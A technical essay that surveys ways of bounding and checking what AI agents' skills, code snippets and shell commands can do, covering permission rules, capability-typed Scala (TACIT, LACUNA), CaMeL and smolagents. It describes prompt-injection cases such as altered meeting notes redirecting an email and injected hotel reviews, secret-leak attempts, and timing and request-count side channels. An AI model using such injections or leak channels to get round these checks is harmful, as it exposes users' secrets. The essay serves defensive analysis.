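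To get a sound list for a skill, an auditor has to add the effects of the agent's tools to those of the scripts. With $B(a)$ for the tools that agent $a$ can run,

$$\text{eff}(\text{skill}) \subseteq \text{eff}(\text{scripts}) \cup \bigcup_{t \in B(a)} \text{eff}(t).$$

A skill's possible effects depend on the tools of the agent that uses it, including the tools of any other agents it can hand over to. If an agent has only `read_file` and `search_web`, the skill's instructions can't make it send an email, though a search query could still carry data out. If one of the tools runs shell commands, the instructions could cause nearly any effect.

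SkillScope, Wu and colleagues' system, tries to shorten this list by combining a skill's instructions and scripts in one graph of actions. It marks actions that don't fit the skill's stated purpose, generates user requests that would lead to them, and runs the skill with and without each action. An action counts as over-privileged if the user's request didn't authorise it or if the task succeeds without it. For example, sending a report to a server is over-privileged if the user only wants to read the report locally, but acceptable if the user asks for it to be sent.

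SkillScope judged 6,590 of 68,312 skills from public marketplaces, or 9.6%, to be over-privileged. This number may be too high. The researchers tested the system on 200 skills they had labelled by hand, half of them over-privileged, and it scored an F1 of 94.53%. That score is consistent with 95 correct detections and 6 false alarms among the 100 benign skills. If the system also wrongly flags 6% of the benign skills in the marketplaces, roughly 3,900 of the 6,590 are false alarms. But six cases are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and at 2% there would be only about 1,300 false alarms. Some publishers also deliberately hide what a skill does, which makes missed cases more likely.

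### Faults that leave the list of effects unchanged

Tools and skills run inside the agent's runtime, a larger program that loads skills, picks the function for each tool call and checks permissions. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, studied the runtime of OpenClaw, an agent that people install on their own computers. They collected 446 published security notices about it and used the older 229 to write extra rules for Semgrep and CodeQL. On the newer 217, these rules raised recall from 21.7% to 66.8% for Semgrep and from 13.8% to 75.1% for CodeQL.

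The largest category was authorisation bypass, where someone gets the program to do something they have no right to do. The 446 notices included 77 of these. Semgrep's standard rules found 23% of them and CodeQL's found 9%. The extra rules raised this to 58% for Semgrep and 81% for CodeQL.

These numbers are generous, though, because the researchers counted a fault as found if a rule flagged anything in a file that the later fix changed, so the flagged code could be unrelated to the fault. The 77 cases also include some that the researchers used to write the rules. When they ran the rules on the current version of OpenClaw, they got more than 7,000 findings, and only 6 of the 50 they checked were real faults. The rules still do well on faults with a recognisable pattern, such as following a link out of a permitted folder.

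Authorisation is harder because the fault is often a missing check, and the code around it can look fine:

```python
def delete_note(user, note_id):
    require_login(user)
    notes.delete(note_id)
```

Any logged-in user can delete anyone's notes. That may be intended in a shared notebook but is a serious fault in a private one, and the code is the same in both cases. Adding a check that the user owns the note would fix the private notebook but not change the tool's effects, because the tool can still delete notes. An incomplete denylist (a list of what is forbidden) causes the same difficulty, because the code that checks the list is correct and finding the missing entries requires knowing what should be forbidden. Even with the extra rules, Semgrep found only 6 of 16 such faults and CodeQL found 8.

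Call graphs also omit the order of calls, so a runtime that runs a skill's setup script before asking for permission has the same call graph edges as one that asks first. An analyser can detect this mistake from the control-flow graph if it knows which function checks permission.

Zhang, Li and their co-authors suggest finding missing ownership checks by inferring the intended policy from the rest of the program. If every other function that changes a note first checks who owns it, an analyser could flag `delete_note` for lacking that check. They haven't built such an analyser, and it would fail in a program whose developer forgot the check everywhere.

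## How is code checked when an agent writes it during a task?

Any check on a snippet that an agent writes during a task has to be automatic and fast, because the agent program usually runs the snippet straight away. An auditor can spend days on the agent program itself or on a tool, since both exist before the task begins.

### Agents that act by writing code

*Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposed CodeAct, a design in which an agent acts on its surroundings only by writing Python. Most earlier agents wrote the name of one tool and its arguments in a fixed format. In CodeAct, an interpreter (a program that runs code directly) runs each snippet and returns the output or error message to the model, which then writes the next snippet. A snippet can store results in variables, call a tool in a loop, or pass one tool's result to another without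 waiting for the model.

The researchers compared code with two other formats, JSON and plain text, using 17 models and 82 tasks that mostly needed several tools. Code had or tied for the highest success rate with 12 of the models, including one tie at 0%. The best model, a version of GPT-4, solved 74.4% of the tasks with code and 53.7% with plain text, its next-best format. On simpler tasks that needed one tool call, code did best with only 8 of the 17 models. These models are now old, so the figures help explain why the idea caught on but don't show how large the advantage is today.

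Several companies now let a model write code that calls a developer's tools as functions. According to Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling*, Claude can write this code in Python. To check the expenses of 20 employees, for example, it can write one script instead of making 20 separate tool calls, and only the script's final output goes back to the model. The developer marks which tools the code may call, and the script pauses at each call until the developer's software returns a result. In OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling*, the model writes JavaScript. OpenAI recommends ordinary tool calls for work that requires approval, presumably because approving a program means approving all its calls at once.

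Cloudflare's *Code Mode* gives an agent only two tools, `search()` and `execute()`. The agent can use any of the company's online services by passing code to `execute()`. Because the agent's list of tools is the same whether the code reads a setting or changes one, someone has to analyse the code to find out which it does.

### Why snippets are easier to analyse than ordinary software

The worst-case time for Andersen's analysis grows with the cube of the program's size, but snippets are short, and for a snippet of size 20 the cube is only 8,000. A checker can therefore use flow-sensitive and context-sensitive methods that would take too long on a large application.

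The checker also has a list of the tools the snippet can use, because the agent program supplies them. It may have a list of the libraries too. The container in Anthropic's *Code execution tool* has no internet access, so a snippet can import only the libraries that Anthropic has already installed. Someone could label the functions in those libraries once, as Capslock does for Go, and use the labels for every snippet. Without such labels, checking a three-line snippet that imports a large library means analyzing the library's code too.

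Snippets are also cheap to rewrite. Developers rarely restructure an application to suit an analyser, but a checker can send a snippet back to the agent with a reason. Take the two lines that read a tool's name from a file and call `getattr(tools, name)(topic)`. The checker can reply that it can't tell which tool this calls, and the agent can write this instead:

```python
name = open("next.txt").read().strip()
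if name == "search_web":
    search_web(topic)
elif name == "read_file":
    read_file(topic)
else:
    print("unexpected name:", name)
```

Now the checker can list `search_web` and `read_file` and rule out `send_email`, whatever the file contains.

There is some evidence that having agents rewrite rejected code adds little delay. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes TACIT, a system that makes agents write in a restricted, typed form of Scala and runs only the snippets that compile. On simulated customer-service tasks with three models, between 0.32% and 7.93% of snippets had to be retried, usually just once or twice. Each check took less than a second. A Python checker that rejects unclear calls might reject more or fewer snippets, but each retry should take about as long, since most of that time goes to the model writing new code.

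### Why they are also harder

The agent has to wait for each check. The approximate interpretation that Laursen and colleagues developed took 4.5 seconds per program on average. That delay hardly matters to a developer who runs it once, but it would add seven and a half minutes to a task in which an agent writes 100 snippets.

The biggest difficulty is that a snippet may depend on what earlier snippets left behind. Suppose an agent writes this:

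```python
def report(text):
    send_email("ana@example.com", text)
```

This defines a function but sends nothing, because nothing calls `report`. A reachability analysis of the snippet correctly finds no tools. A minute later, the agent writes:

```python
report(search_web(topic))
```

This line calls `search_web` and a function named `report`, which the snippet doesn't define. If the checker ignores names it doesn't recognise, it lists only `search_web`, and the program sends an email with a tool that appears on neither list. A more careful checker flags `report` as an unresolved call. The checker has to analyse both snippets together to get the right answer, `search_web` and `send_email`.

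The right unit is therefore the whole session, meaning all the snippets that share an interpreter. The checker doesn't have to start again each time. It can save what each name may hold after one snippet and use that as the starting point for the next. For snippets $s_1, s_2, \ldots$, this gives

$$pt_i = \text{analyse}(s_i,\ pt_{i-1}),$$

where $pt_0$ contains the agent's tools. In the example, $pt_1(\text{report})$ contains the function that sends the email, so the checker can follow the call when it gets to the next snippet. TACIT does much the same with types. It checks every snippet in a session against the definitions that earlier snippets left.

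Anthropic keeps a container for up to 30 days, and with programmatic tool calling, Python variables persist for as long as the developer keeps reusing the container. An agent could therefore call `report` weeks after defining it. Files persist too, so the checker must also track any code that one snippet saves for a later one to import.

If a Python snippet fails on its fourth line, the first three lines have already run and their assignments remain. CodeAct-style agents routinely fail, read the error message and try again, so the checker's record must also include the effects of snippets that didn't finish.

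When the agent writes a new snippet, the earlier ones have already run, so the checker can read a variable's value from the interpreter. For example, if an earlier snippet read `name` from a file, static analysis of the text can't determine its value, but the interpreter has it. The checker would then be combining static analysis with runtime values, and it would have to make sure that nothing still running in the background could change them.

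### The check, step by step

Here is a snippet that uses two libraries, in a setup where `search_web` returns its results as JSON text:

```python
import json as j
from requests import get

find = search_web
pages = j.loads(find(topic))
get(pages[0]["url"])
```

Suppose the policy permits `search_web` and the whole `json` library, requires approval for `requests.get`, and forbids `send_email`. Importing `requests` is permitted.

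The checker first parses the snippet. If parsing fails, the code can't run as Python anyway, so the checker returns the error to the agent. Next, it collects the imports and the calls. The imports matter even if the snippet never uses them, because importing a Python module runs the code at its top level. The checker then resolves aliases, using the saved record of the session for names that the snippet doesn't define, and compares the results with the policy:

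| In the snippet | What it refers to | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| `import json as j` | the `json` library | permitted |
| `from requests import get` | the `requests` library | permitted |
| `find(topic)` | `search_web` | permitted |
| `j.loads(...)` | `json.loads` | permitted |
| `get(...)` | `requests.get` | needs approval |

A checker that skipped alias resolution would look for functions called `find` and `get` in the policy and find neither.

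Finally, the checker decides what to do. Let $R$ be the set of functions that it finds reachable, $A$ the permitted set and $F$ the forbidden set. A cautious rule is:

- refuse if $R \cap F \neq \emptyset$;
- run if $R \subseteq A$ and there are no unresolved calls;
- otherwise ask the user.

In the example, the checker prompts the user because `requests.get` is in neither $A$ nor $F$. The prompt should show more than the function's name, since the address comes from a search result and could point to any site.

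The rule's guarantee depends on the accuracy of $R$. If the analysis misses a call to `send_email`, the checker may run the snippet without asking. If the analysis over-approximates, the checker will sometimes refuse a harmless snippet, but the agent can usually rewrite it.

Odersky and colleagues warn that people tire of confirmation requests and tend to ignore them. It therefore seems better for the agent to first rewrite an unclear snippet, then ask the user only about calls that are still unclear or that need permission.

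### Shell commands

Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex also write commands for the shell. One line can contain several of them:

```text
cd repo; git status | head
```

This moves to the folder `repo`, uses git (a program that tracks changes to code) to list the changed files, and shows the first ten lines of the output. The semicolon separates commands that run one after the other, and the vertical bar passes the output of `git status` to `head`.

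Claude Code checks commands against deny, ask and allow rules, in that order. It stops at the first match, so a narrow allow rule can't make an exception to a broad deny rule. A rule such as `git log *` covers every command that starts with `git log`.

Before matching a command line against its rules, Claude Code splits it at semicolons, vertical bars, line breaks and operators such as `&&`, which runs the next command only if the previous one succeeded. A deny or ask rule applies if it matches any part, including one inside a loop. The line runs without a prompt only if every part matches an allow rule or is on a built-in list of read-only commands. If Claude Code can't parse the line, it asks the user, much as a careful analyser reports a call it can't resolve.

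In the example, the parts are `cd repo`, `git status` and `head`. If `repo` is inside the folder where the agent is working, all three are read-only. But in Manual mode, Claude Code still asks for permission, because the command changes to a different folder and then runs git. A folder can contain hooks, which are scripts that git runs automatically, so even `git status` might run code that someone else put there.

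Codex's rules, which OpenAI's *Rules* describes as experimental, control which commands can run outside its sandbox. Each rule matches commands by their opening words and either allows them, prompts the user or forbids them. If a line consists of plain words joined by semicolons, vertical bars, `&&` or `||`, Codex parses it, splits it and compares each part with the rules. It then applies the strictest decision to the whole line.

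Suppose a user has written allow rules for `git status` and `head` but none for `cd`:

| Part | Claude Code's built-in list | Codex with these two rules |
|---|---|---|
| `cd repo` | read-only | no matching rule |
| `git status` | read-only | allowed |
| `head` | read-only | allowed |
| Whole line | asks, because git runs in a new folder | not automatically allowed |

If a third rule allowed `cd`, Codex would run the line outside the sandbox without asking the user. OpenAI describes no special case in the rules for changing folders before running git, so the user who writes the rules has to account for git hooks.

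Codex and Claude Code also treat more complicated lines differently. If a line contains a variable, a wildcard, a loop or a redirection (such as `> out.txt`, which sends output to a file), Codex doesn't split it and applies the rules to the whole script as one command. An allow rule for `git status` then doesn't match, so it can't approve the line. Claude Code splits a line that contains a redirection and checks the target file against its rules for reading and editing files.

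### What does `python build.py` do?

Splitting doesn't help with this command:

```text
python build.py
```

It has one part, which starts Python and tells it to run the file `build.py`. The file might contain this:

```python
import shutil, subprocess

shutil.rmtree("dist")
subprocess.run(["npm", "run", "build"])
```

This deletes the folder `dist` and then starts npm, a program commonly used to rebuild websites. The command would look the same if the script npm runs only printed the date, or if it sent an email.

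A rule that allows `python build.py` allows whatever code `build.py` contains when the command runs. The agent may have edited the file since the user approved the command. Anthropic notes that Claude Code's rules about reading and editing files don't apply to a script that opens files itself.

To find out what the command may do, a checker would have to analyse `build.py` like any other Python program. It would find `shutil.rmtree` and `subprocess.run`, and would then have to follow the command that starts npm. npm looks up `build` in a settings file, which contains another shell command. The call graph for this two-word command therefore passes from the shell to Python, to a settings file and back to the shell. The checker also has to make sure that the file it read is the one that runs, for example by keeping a copy.

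### Matching names and bounding effects

A permission rule checks the words of a command, but the command's effects also depend on the files it reads, the folder it runs in and the programs it starts. This is true even of `git status`, which sounds harmless and doesn't mention a script.

This makes denylists especially hard to get right. Let $C_e$ be the set of commands that can produce some effect $e$, such as deleting a file. A denylist $D$ blocks the effect completely only if

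$$C_e \subseteq D,$$

whereas an allowlist $A$ blocks it if

$$A \cap C_e = \emptyset.$$

An auditor can verify an allowlist by examining only the commands on it, but to verify a denylist, they need to know every command on the machine that can produce the effect it is meant to block, including those of programs installed later. *One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) tested 1,709 real denylists against seven kinds of file operation and found that, depending on the operation, 69.0% to 98.6% of the lists that aimed to block it failed to block it fully.

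Anthropic says that a deny or ask rule for shell commands "isn't a security boundary around the program". It recommends a sandbox for limits that must not depend on how a command is written. Deny rules still help prevent mistakes because they block the form of a command that the agent usually writes.

With an allowlist, nobody has to think of every command, but somebody still has to know what each entry can do. If `python build.py` is on the list, the auditor can't conclude that $A \cap C_e$ is empty without analysing the script. Rules that are applied to each command separately can also allow a harmful combination. Odersky and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads a secret in one step and sends it out in a later one, where the rules permit both steps.

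TACIT can prevent this kind of leak within its own Scala code, but its guarantee doesn't cover programs that the code starts. It relies on an allowlist of commands for those programs, and Odersky and colleagues recommend adding a sandbox where security is critical.

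## Can a restricted language make the list complete?

The methods so far try to find the calls in existing code. If an agent is writing new code, its developer can instead require it to use a language that prevents hidden calls. One way is to ban storing functions in variables and tables. A less drastic option is to let functions be stored or passed anywhere, but require each function's type to state which effects it can produce.

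### Capabilities

This option relies on *object capabilities*, an idea that goes back to work by Dennis and Van Horn in 1966. A capability is a program value that code must hold in order to produce a given effect, and code can't forge one. Here is the idea in Python notation:

```python
def notify(mail, text):
    mail.send("ana@example.com", text)
```

In a capability-safe language, `notify` can send an email only because its caller passes it `mail`. If a piece of code never gets `mail` or anything that contains it, an auditor can rule out emails from that code without reading it.

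Ordinary Python doesn't limit a function to the objects its caller passes. Any function can run `import smtplib` to load the standard library module for sending email. A capability-safe language therefore can't allow unrestricted globals, which are powerful objects that any code can use by name.

The language must also ban reflection, because code that looks up classes and functions by name can reach ones that nobody gave it. It must ban unchecked casts too, which make the compiler treat a value as having a different type without checking. If a function's type shows that it may use `mail`, a cast could remove that part of the type, and the compiler would then treat the function as unable to use `mail`.

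### Capture sets

TACIT, which Odersky and colleagues built at the Swiss university EPFL, uses a feature of Scala 3 called *capture checking*. It adds a capture set to a value's type, listing the capabilities that the value may hold on to and use. For functions, the types look like this:

| Type | What the function does |
|---|---|
| `String ->{mail} Unit` | takes text, returns nothing, may use `mail` |
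| `String ->{mail, files} Unit` | the same, but may use `mail` and `files` |
| `String -> Unit` | the same, but uses no capabilities |
| `String => Unit` | the same, but may use any capability |

A function with an empty capture set is *pure*. It can compute a result from its argument, but it can't write a file or send anything.

A function with capture set $A$ fits where the program allows capture set $B$ if $A \subseteq B$. A pure function therefore fits anywhere, but a function that may use `mail` doesn't fit where the program requires a pure one.

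Here are the important lines of the running example in slightly simplified Scala:

```scala
val actions = Map("find" -> searchWeb, "keep" -> summarise)
actions(choice)(topic)
```

Suppose `searchWeb` has the capture set `{web}` and `summarise` has `{files}`. The functions in the table share one type, so the compiler gives them the set `{web, files}`. The last line may use either capability but can't use `mail`, even if `choice` comes from a web page. The program wouldn't compile if it stored `sendEmail` in a table of this type.

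The guarantee makes the list somewhat less precise, so it is longer than it needs to be when `choice` is always `"find"`. The type merges all the entries of the table, much like the simple version of Andersen's analysis, so the compiler can't rule out `files`.

The checking also resembles Andersen's method. According to *What's in the Box* (2025), the compiler goes through the typed syntax tree a second time, collects inclusion constraints between capture sets, and solves them by propagation. On Scala's standard library this took less than 15% of the total compilation time. The compiler can also check each function without analyzing the bodies of the functions it calls, because their types already state their capture sets. Odersky and colleagues point out that a precise whole-program analysis of functions stored in variables can take exponential time.

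### Scoped access and safe mode

TACIT is an MCP server, so the agent that uses it can be written in any language. The agent's Scala snippets can affect the outside world only through TACIT's library. To read a file, for example, a snippet asks for access to a folder:

```scala
requestFileSystem("/data") { fs =>
  fs.access("notes.txt").read()
}
```

The library creates the capability `fs`, passes it to the block between the braces, and invalidates it when the block ends. A snippet might try to keep the access for later by returning a function:

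```scala
val later = requestFileSystem("/data") { fs =>
  () => fs.access("notes.txt").read()
}
```

The returned function has the capture set `{fs}`. But `fs` exists only inside the block, so the type of `later` can't refer to it, and the compiler rejects the snippet.

Similar requests give access to a set of network hosts or commands. The types don't specify which folder, host or command a snippet may use, because those are ordinary text that the snippet could compute. The library checks them during the run and refuses, for instance, any path outside the requested folder. So the compiler can establish that a snippet never uses the network, but not which permitted hosts a snippet with network access will contact.

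TACIT compiles every snippet in *safe mode*, a subset of Scala without reflection, unchecked casts, or the annotations that turn off parts of the checking. Code in safe mode can use global objects only if they are safe. Some global capabilities are acceptable because capture checking includes them in the capture set of any function that uses them. A library counts as safe if it compiles in safe mode or if a programmer, who is then responsible for checking it, marks it `@assumeSafe`.

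Scala's *Safe Mode* gives an example that would suit the agent with `send_email`. The agent's code cannot use the ordinary mail library. Instead, a small wrapper marked `@assumeSafe` shows each email to the user and sends it only after the user agrees. To check whether the agent can send an email without approval, an auditor needs to read only the wrapper, not every snippet.

For this to work, the user has to trust the Scala compiler, TACIT's library, the runtime that executes the compiled code and, in some setups, a local language model. The agent's main model, the snippets it writes, and the files and web pages it reads can all be untrusted. Machine-checked proofs show that the basic type system is sound, but Odersky and colleagues say that safe mode's guarantees need a further argument. The Scala documentation still describes capture checking as "highly experimental and unstable".

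### An accepted and a rejected program

Suppose a company wants an agent to process a secret key without seeing it. TACIT returns the contents of secret files in a wrapper called `Classified`. The agent's code can transform the contents with `map`, which accepts only pure functions and wraps the result again. The compiler accepts this snippet:

```scala
requestFileSystem("secrets") {
  val key = readClassified("secrets/github.txt")
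  val tidy = key.map(k => k.trim)
  println(tidy)
}
```

The function `k => k.trim` removes spaces from the ends of the key and needs no capability, so its capture set is empty, as `map` requires. The `println` on the next line has an effect, but it is outside `map` and receives only the wrapped value. The agent receives `Classified(****)`, and the user sees the real key through a separate channel.

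Now replace the third line with one that prints the key from inside `map`:

```scala
  val tidy = key.map(k => println(k))
```

In TACIT's library, `println` needs a capability for output, which Scala passes to it without the programmer having to write it. Call it `io`. The compiler reasons as follows:

1. The function calls `println`, so its capture set is `{io}`.
2. `map` expects a pure function, whose capture set is $\{\}$.
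3. $\{io\} \not\subseteq \{\}$, so the types don't match.

The compiler rejects the whole snippet, so none of it runs. One of the models in the TACIT experiments wrote nearly the same code, which failed with an error that the capability "cannot flow into capture set {}". The compiler can reject the code without identifying the text as a key or `println` as a leak. Writing the key to a file inside `map` fails for the same reason.

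An agent that can't see a document can still have it summarised. TACIT's function `chat` sends wrapped text to the trusted local model and returns a wrapped answer. `chat` is typed on the assumption that the model has no tools and retains nothing between requests. The compiler can't verify this, so whoever sets up the model has to ensure it.

### Experiments with TACIT

Odersky and colleagues tested two models on a software project with a folder of secrets. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with each of 10 prompt injections, for 120 trials. They added 11 malicious requests, of which 5 asked for secrets directly and 6 used a false pretext, such as an administrator's emergency. Each model went through all 131 trials twice, once with the secrets wrapped in `Classified` and once with them as plain text.

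With the wrapper, no secret appeared in either model's output. Without it, the results were:

| Model | Leaks in 120 injection trials | Leaks in 11 malicious requests | Trials without a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 2 | 98.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 3 | 8 | 91.6% |

The overall percentages understate the risk of the unprotected setup, because only 11 of the 131 trials involved malicious requests. MiniMax M2.5 leaked secrets in 8 of those 11.

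Only 13 of the 262 unprotected trials leaked anything, so the experiment contains few attacks that clearly would have succeeded without the types. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted all 120 injections by itself, so those trials provide little evidence of what the types added. The case for TACIT rests mainly on the compiler's rules, and the trials are a check that the implementation follows them.

The researchers also used AgentDojo, an existing benchmark that plants prompt injections in an agent's banking, office, chat and travel tools. In roughly 1,900 trials with two models, the benchmark counted one injection as successful. The user had asked the agent to book a hotel, and an attacker had put a recommendation for a different hotel in the reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but also quoted the reviews, which the policy allowed. The attack counted as a success because the other hotel's name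 appeared in the answer.

### Does typed code make agents worse at their tasks?

A safe language isn't much use if models can't work in it. The researchers compared TACIT with ordinary tool calls by testing three models on airline and retail tasks from τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations. TACIT did better in all six comparisons, by 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points. The researchers suggest that typed results and compiler errors gave the models clearer information than raw JSON.

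On SWE-bench Lite, which consists of 300 real software problems, MiniMax M2.5 solved 41.7% with TACIT and 43.3% with ordinary tools. The difference is five problems, which could easily be chance.

Retries were rare in the customer-service tests, and only DeepSeek V3.2 on airline tasks needed them for more than 2% of its snippets. Typical mistakes were unrelated to security. For example, models wrote `$50` instead of `$$50` in Scala strings where a dollar sign has a special meaning.

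A later system from the same group had more trouble. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, let a running Scala program ask a model for code at a particular point and compile the answer as if a programmer had written it there. The code can use only the names available at that point, so a developer can change its permissions from one step to the next. If $C$ is the set of capabilities available to the code, then

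$$\text{eff}(\text{code}) \subseteq \bigcup_{c \in C} \text{eff}(c).$$

An agent might have `files` while it reads a report and `web` while it searches, but never both at once.

LACUNA solved 76.0% of 392 τ²-bench tasks with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, compared with 90.0% for ordinary tool calls. This gap of 14 percentage points is large, although Zhao and colleagues call the results "on par". On retail tasks, the compiler rejected 22.4% of the model's code. With a weaker model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it rejected 89% of the code on telecom tasks, and most turns made no progress. Zhao and colleagues suspect that models struggle partly because they have seen less Scala than Python in training.

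LACUNA and TACIT differ in design and were tested with different models, so the cause of the gap is unclear. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that agents can switch to typed code without losing performance. An agent's usefulness depends on the model's skill, but the safety guarantee doesn't, because code that fails to compile never runs.

LACUNA also let through eight of about 1,900 AgentDojo injections. Zhao and colleagues explain that the compiler can't stop an attacker who gets the model to misuse a capability the task needs. If a task requires `mail`, the compiler can't tell whether an email is going to the right person.

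### Restricted Python

Models write Python more readily than Scala, so some developers restrict Python instead. They replace the normal interpreter with one that supports only part of the language and makes checks while running the code.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a defence against prompt injection that uses two language models. One reads the user's request and writes a plan as a program in restricted Python. The other reads untrusted material such as emails, and has no tools. Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", describes an attack that this split alone does not prevent. Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes can replace Bob's address with their own, and the plan will send them the document.

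CaMeL's interpreter therefore labels each value with its origin and who may access it. Before every tool call, it checks the labels on the arguments against a policy for that tool (Tallam and Miller, 2025, *Operationalizing CaMeL*). If an address came from the notes, its label shows that, and the interpreter can block the email or ask the user, according to TechSpot. CaMeL stands for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", but its capabilities are these labels on data, not object capabilities.

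The plans can't define their own functions, recursive ones included. Odersky and colleagues argue that CaMeL couldn't lift this restriction and still give guarantees in advance without a very expensive analysis. They also object that the labels disappear once a value enters a model's conversation as ordinary text. (They built the competing system, though the objection seems reasonable.)

On AgentDojo, CaMeL and TACIT each let one injection through with the same two models. The TACIT paper calls the two systems' usefulness comparable, but the results behind the average differ widely by task and model. With o4-mini-high, CaMeL completed 81.4% of office tasks and TACIT 52.9%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, CaMeL completed 1.4% of travel tasks and TACIT 64.3%.

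smolagents, a library from the company Hugging Face for agents that write Python, has a simpler interpreter. It parses a snippet into a syntax tree and then executes the tree one operation at a time, as Hugging Face explains. It restricts which libraries a snippet can import and which built-in functions it can call, and by default it stops after 30 seconds. It doesn't record where data came from. Hugging Face's *Python code executors* states that this interpreter "is not a security sandbox" and recommends running untrusted code on an isolated remote system.

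| System | What it forbids | When it checks |
|---|---|---|
| TACIT | Reflection, unchecked casts, unsafe libraries, and effects without the right capability | Before the run, except for the names of folders, hosts and commands |
| CaMeL | User-defined functions, and tool calls whose data violates the policy | During the run |
| smolagents | Imports and built-in functions that aren't permitted | During the run |

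A check during the run has the advantage that every value is available. An interpreter that reaches `getattr(tools, name)(topic)` can look at `name` and doesn't have to consider every string it might hold. The disadvantage is that it can't provide a list beforehand, and it may stop too late:

```python
send_email("ana@example.com", "The report is ready.")
import forbidden_library
```

An interpreter that checks each operation just before running it sends the email and then refuses the import. The recipient believes the report is ready, although the rest of the task failed. A compiler like TACIT's would reject an equivalent snippet before it ran, so no email would go out.

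### What the types don't cover

The types don't cover other programs that a snippet starts, which is why TACIT also needs an allowlist of commands.

Information can also leak without any forbidden call. Tallam and Miller give this example for CaMeL:

```python
for i in range(secret):
    fetch("ping")
```

Each request is harmless, but someone who reads the server's log can count the requests and learn the number. TACIT's types would prevent this particular leak, because the code can access a wrapped number only inside `map`, where it can't make network requests.

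But a pure function can take longer for some secrets than for others. If it runs for a second when the first bit of a key is 1 and finishes at once when that bit is 0, anyone who can time the function learns the bit. At one bit per call, 128 calls would reveal a 128-bit key. Odersky and colleagues say that TACIT doesn't cover leaks through timing or through whether a computation finishes.

Mistakes in trusted code are another gap. Suppose a programmer marks a library `@assumeSafe`, believing that it only caches earlier results. If the library also writes those results to a log file, the compiler will still treat a function that calls it as pure, and secrets could end up in the log. The compiler accepts the annotation without checking it, so the auditor has to read every library marked this way.

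Somebody also has to write the typed interfaces. The reusable part of TACIT is about 1,000 lines of Scala, and writing it requires a good understanding of capture checking. Each new set of tools also needs its own interface. Those for airline and retail tasks are a few hundred lines each, about as long as the JSON descriptions they replace. Odersky and colleagues suggest that agents could help write these interfaces, with people reviewing the result.

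The reviewers would have to decide which data needs protection, because the compiler only enforces the types declared in the interface. TACIT's interface for the AgentDojo travel tasks wraps hotel reviews in `Classified`, presumably because attackers can write in them. But it returns the user's passport and credit card numbers as ordinary text, and `sendEmail` accepts ordinary text as its message, so the types would not stop a snippet from emailing the card number to a stranger.

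## Can a language model do the analysis?

A restricted language only helps with new code. Existing Python programs still contain calls such as `getattr(tools, name)(topic)`, which a conventional analysis leaves unresolved. A person might work out which function is called from a comment, the documentation or the contents of `next.txt`, and a language model can also read these. The model could replace the analyser, fill in facts the analyser lacks, or set up the problem so that a sound analysis can solve it.

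### Letting a model read the code

OpenAI's *Why Codex Security Doesn’t Include a SAST Report* (2026) makes the case for replacing the analyser. SAST (static application security testing) scanners trace untrusted data to sensitive operations, among other things. Codex Security, OpenAI's product for finding vulnerabilities, starts from the code and what the system is meant to do, rather than from a scanner's report.

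OpenAI argues that tracing data isn't the hard part of finding the worst vulnerabilities. Often the program has a check, and the hard part is telling whether the check works. Its example is a website that compares an address with an allowlist, decodes it, and then redirects the visitor:

```python
if ALLOWED.match(url):
    redirect(unquote(url))
```

Suppose `ALLOWED` accepts addresses that begin with a single slash, which lead to pages on the same site. The address `/%2Fevil.example` passes, but `unquote` then turns `%2F` into a second slash, and browsers treat `//evil.example` as a different site. A scanner can report that the data passes through a check and a decoder, but finding the fault requires working out what the check still guarantees after decoding.

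OpenAI gives three reasons for not giving the model a scanner's report. The model may spend too much effort on code the scanner has already checked. It may adopt the scanner's assumptions, for example about which functions make data safe. It also becomes hard to measure what the model found by itself. *Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning* (2026) adds that conventional tools need handwritten models of libraries and language features, which take a lot of expert work to write.

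These arguments are strongest for finding bugs. Codex Security tries to trigger a suspected fault in a sandbox, and a working attack proves that the fault exists, regardless of why the model suspected it. But no single run can prove that a program never calls `send_email`. OpenAI is describing its own product, and the post contains no measurements. OpenAI still considers scanners very important for enforcing coding standards and catching known patterns.

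### Call graphs built by models

Venkatesh, Sunil and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Large Language Models for Type and Call Graph*, asked 24 models to build call graphs for 126 small test programs in Python and 126 in JavaScript. They compared the models with PyCG and with Jelly, a JavaScript tool that uses the approximate interpretation described earlier:

| Language | Tool or model | Programs with no missed call | Programs with no false call |
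|---|---|---|---|
| Python | PyCG | 110 | 107 |
| Python | Mistral Large | 79 | 76 |
| JavaScript | Jelly | 85 | 49 |
| JavaScript | GPT-4o | 64 | 44 |
| JavaScript | Mistral Large | 54 | 51 |

PyCG took 0.41 seconds to analyse the whole Python set, and Mistral Large took about nine minutes. PyCG's developers made the Python tests, so the tests may favour PyCG. Gemma 2 9B, a small model, reported no false calls in 120 of the Python programs but found every call in only 4, presumably because it reported very few calls.

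Those models are now old. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *An Execution-Verified Multi-Language Benchmark for Code Semantic Reasoning*, tested ten models, including several from 2026, on 2,129 programs adapted from open-source code. They ran each program on a single input and recorded its calls. Claude Opus 4.6 did best overall:

| Language | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 85.3% | 73.7% |
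| JavaScript | 72.6% | 58.5% |
| Java | 87.7% | 65.3% |

The benchmark's figures understate the model's precision for an auditor's purposes. In one program, the model listed a call in an `else` branch that the test input didn't reach. The benchmark counted this as a mistake, but an auditor would want the call on the list.

The missed calls are more worrying, because the programs were short. The Python ones averaged 41 lines and 3.4 call edges. If a model finds each edge with probability 0.853, independently of the others, it misses at least one in 38% of programs with three edges. Newer models may do better. The researchers didn't run any conventional tools on these programs, so it's unclear whether 2026 models now outperform PyCG.

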